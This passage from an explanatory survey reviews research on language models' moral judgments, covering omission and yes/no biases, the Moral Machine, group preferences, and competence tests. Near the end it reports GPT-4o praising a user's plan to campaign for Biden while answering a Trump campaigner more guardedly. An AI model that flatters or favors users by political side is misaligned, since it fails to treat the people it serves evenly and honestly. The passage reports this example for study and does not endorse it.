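Delphi's test examples came from the same collection as its training examples, so its score is weak evidence of how well it judges unfamiliar cases. A system can also do well on such a test by relying on particular phrases. If it had learned only that the words "to save a child" usually make an act acceptable, it would judge the bear case correctly, but it would also accept killing a bear to save a child a long walk.

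Many later studies report the correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, even if they aren't equal. Suppose people rate stealing from a charity at −4, telling a white lie at −1 and returning a wallet at +3, on a scale from −5 to 5. A model that rates them at −2, +1 and +5 correlates perfectly with people. But all its ratings are two points higher than people's, so it rates the white lie as good rather than bad.

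Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard's team compared two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but also had large errors, differing clearly from the averages in 52 of the 60 situations.

An average also hides disagreement. If half a group rates assisted dying at −4 and the other half at +4, the average is 0, the same as for an act that everyone considers neutral. A model that predicts 0 for both matches the averages exactly. An advisor that relied on those predictions might tell someone whose father has asked for help to die that the choice has no moral importance.

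### Biases that models share with people, and one they add

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the best-known comparison of models with people. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families, asking them either to advise someone or to answer as a research participant would. The first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Two later studies had 474 and 491 human participants. Some dilemmas came from psychology experiments, and the researchers modeled others on Reddit posts about personal conflicts.

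The models showed a stronger omission bias than people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. An advisor with this tendency might tell the woman whose brother drives drunk not to report him if she asks "Should I report him?", but not to keep quiet if she asks "Should I keep quiet?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* explains that people did not show this bias toward "no".

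To find out where the biases come from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, another had been trained further as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had learned from people's choices in psychology experiments. The comparison suggests that the biases probably arise when developers turn a model into a chatbot. If so, the models did not simply copy them from human writing. Developers may reward caution during this training, and both doing nothing and saying "no" can look cautious, but the comparison does not test that explanation.

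Models copy some human patterns. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they do not have to use their own hands, and *A moral Turing test*, the published version of Garcia and colleagues' study, found the same difference in two GPT-3.5 models. Whether this pattern or omission bias counts as an error depends on the standards of the person receiving the advice. The preference for answering "no" is easier to classify as an error, because hardly anyone would defend it.

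### Testing for inaction with paired questions

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of omission bias. In one of their scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying on the road in pain. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with the driver, and the question is whether the driver should have the friend do it. In the paired version, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver should stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times has favored inaction, even though inaction spares the deer in the first version and lets it be killed in the second.

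The researchers tested eight models on 218 such pairs:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

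Within each family, the larger model favored inaction less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored inaction least often, but it favored action both times in 23% of pairs, so it was less consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models.

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected the scenarios by having a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and keeping the cases where these simulated philosophers wanted opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models favored inaction in about 30% of the selected pairs and in about 17% of pairs drawn at random from the full set of 657. No people took the test, so we can't tell from it whether the models are more biased than we are.

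A more basic weakness is that the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because choosing inaction always means answering "no". Gemini's apparent preference for action might likewise be a preference for "yes". Asking whether to let the friend go ahead would separate the two explanations, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with different instructions. Asking a model to state a general moral principle before answering, or to think step by step, made it more consistent on average, though both instructions made some models more likely to favor action both times. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue for the opposite made it choose inaction more often. Reflection also did not reduce the effect of order on the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied, so an advisor's designers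 cannot assume that more thought will always help.

Less bias does not by itself make a model a better advisor. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point about decision makers in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. For example, a model with no omission bias could still overrule a parent who refuses a vaccine on principle.

### Whether the newest models still depend on the question's form

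Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 well-known dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying how much the models reasoned before answering. Huang kept the stories the same but varied whether the question was about approving or opposing a course of action, whether "yes" or "no" came first, and whether neutral labels replaced those words.

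Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model favors a certain course when "yes" is the answer that favors it, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is. The effect of the answer format and the model's underlying view are then

format effect = *p*₊ − *p*₋

underlying view = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

Both measures run from −1 to 1. For example, if a model favors diverting a train in 30% of trials when that means answering "yes", and in 90% when it means answering "no", its underlying view is 0.2, slightly in favor of diverting, and the format effect is −0.6, a strong bias toward answering "no".

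For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the format effect was −0.91 when "yes" came first on the list. Huang also reversed the list, which separated this effect into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for its position at the end. With "no" first, the effect would therefore be −0.49. Some of this model's answers were unusable, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect is very large.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost free of the problem, with a format effect of −0.08 that was not distinguishable from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, the model showed a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved, and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. Affirming a proposal in a yes/no question also means saying "yes", so a pull toward affirming can cancel a pull away from that word. This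 differs from siding with the user, because the questions did not reveal any user's opinion.

Reasoning reduced these effects in some models, lowering Sonnet 4.5's format effect by 0.70 and Luna's pull toward affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects at maximum reasoning, but its views on these dilemmas were so firm that the format had little room to change its answers. It might be less steady on harder questions. Every model showed at least one effect distinguishable from zero in every setting.

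The effects were largest when a model was nearly undecided. Boerstler and colleagues' participants were also least consistent when choosing between kidney patients they scored about equally. But a model's answers shifted in a consistent direction, so averaging would not remove the bias. The bias also affects the cases where people most need advice, since few people consult anyone about an easy choice.

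A simple remedy is to let the models state a decision in their own words. When Huang did this in the same experiments and had other models classify the answers, the tested models committed to one course in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses. Their decisions agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each course was (median correlation 0.87). People usually talk to chatbots in ordinary language, so yes/no tests may make the models look less stable than they are in use. However, free answers do not protect a user from the effects of her own wording. The sister might describe her brother as "a drunk driver" one day and as "having had a few drinks" the next, and this experiment did not vary the stories.

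Forced choices can also produce verdicts that a model would not volunteer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already judged. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, so the researchers told them to pick an option. These verdicts can be compared with people's, but a user who didn't press the model to choose might have received no verdict.

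### Whose judgments the models match

A model cannot match everyone, because people disagree. Some evidence on whose views models reflect comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. The models also tended to be more uncompromising than people in their preferences.

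A model that is more uncompromising than people leaves out some human views even when it sides with the majority. If 70% of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians and a model does so every time, it never gives the answer the other 30% would give. An advisor can avoid this without choosing at random, by saying that most people would spare the younger pedestrian and explaining why many would not. To do that well, it has to predict how many people hold each view, and a test of its own verdicts does not measure that ability.

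*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to Llama 3 and other models in several languages and found that their preferences changed with the language. The models' preferences also differed from people's, sometimes very strongly. A bilingual user could therefore get a different answer in each language, with neither answer reflecting the views of the people who speak that language.

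We should be careful with all these results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". If a model's judgments differ between two languages, the difference could come partly from how the translated options are formatted.

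PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* notes that current models learn mostly from Western text, so they might be expected to match Western judgments best. The Moral Machine results don't establish that they do. The psychologists whose work PsyPost describes were concerned that models may also stereotype the moral values of other cultures. If they do, asking a model to advise as a member of some group would produce a caricature of that group's views.

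Consulting several chatbots may not add much variety of moral judgment. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, told six models about actions a user planned to take and recorded whether they praised or criticized each one. The models agreed strongly with each other about everyday ethical actions. The newer models in Huang's experiments also ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar ways, except for Gemini 3 Flash, which consistently differed.

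There is also evidence that models favor some groups of people over others. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or gender. Every model showed significant preferences between groups, and the open-source models favored marginalized groups more strongly. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports a related bias. The great majority of participants in the kidney surveys wanted to ignore race and gender, so an advisor influenced by either would depart from their values, whichever group it favored. Some users, however, may want an advisor to favor disadvantaged groups.

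### Testing competence instead of agreement

If a model can agree with people for the wrong reasons, researchers need another way to test moral competence. In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues identify a second difficulty besides the facsimile problem. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains, moral judgment depends on many interacting considerations, and a competent judge must also handle considerations that are non-moral or irrelevant. A test with a single clear conflict between two values captures little of this.

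Kilov and colleagues assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which tests models as moral assistants, argues that nobody can claim a model reasons well about morality without examining its chain of reasoning. But the facsimile problem applies to reasons too. A proposal by Henselmans and colleagues, described in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, would check whether a justification survives criticism. For example, if a model tells a father to leave more money to the daughter who cared for him, a tester could ask whether the same reason applies to a son who did the same, and see whether the model still accepts that reason.

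*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes a test for structural conditions that any coherent set of values should meet, without comparing models with people. It concludes that current agents built on language models do not meet these conditions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for a condition of this kind, transitivity. A model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness should put honesty above fairness. If it puts fairness above honesty, its advice could depend on which two values the user mentions.

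Designers can use such a test without deciding whose morality is right. But passing it does not show that a model's values are good, since a model that always put the user's profit first would have perfectly transitive values. A model may also fail because it represents people faithfully. A system trained on many people's opinions might inherit a cycle like the one in the majority votes of the three doctors' models. It would then be an accurate summary of the group but a poor advisor for any one person in it.

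Researchers can therefore use these tests to find faults, but they still need people's own standards, or some moral principle, to decide whether a model that passes gives good advice.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic compares Claude to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at her job. The company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, says Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can deal with moral uncertainty and disagreement. The constitution uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

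This approach uses human concepts to keep Claude's reasoning close to ours, and corrects that reasoning by the standard of a wise and virtuous person, who judges better than the average one. It is most like the third view, since it relies on judgment more than on a survey of opinion or a formal description of an ideal observer. It also shares that view's difficulty, because people who agree that an advisor should be wise may disagree about whether a wise person would report her brother.

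OpenAI puts more emphasis on who gives the instructions. Its models should follow a chain of command that includes the company's own rules and the instructions of developers and users. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This approach resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's software, which works from the user's principles within fixed limits, although it covers instructions in general, not only moral advice.

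Both companies acknowledge that these are aims. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. Measured behavior shows how hard it is to avoid taking sides. In one of Peterson's examples from August 2024, GPT-4o answered "That's great!" to a user thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, but told a user thinking of campaigning for Donald Trump that this was a significant decision. Peterson offers these replies only as illustrations, and in his wider test on news sources, trustworthiness explained praise and criticism better than political leaning did. He also found a trade-off, since models could agree strongly with each other about ethical actions only if they praised and criticized users often. A neutral model imposes less on its users but also gives them less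 advice.

These examples are older than the current documents, so they cannot show whether today's models follow those documents. OpenAI updated its Model Spec again on August 18, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. That concerns ignorance, the foible people are most willing to have corrected. For example, a woman might ask how to confront a colleague for lying to her when her own account suggests he was only mistaken. An advisor that points this out may change her judgment without changing her values.
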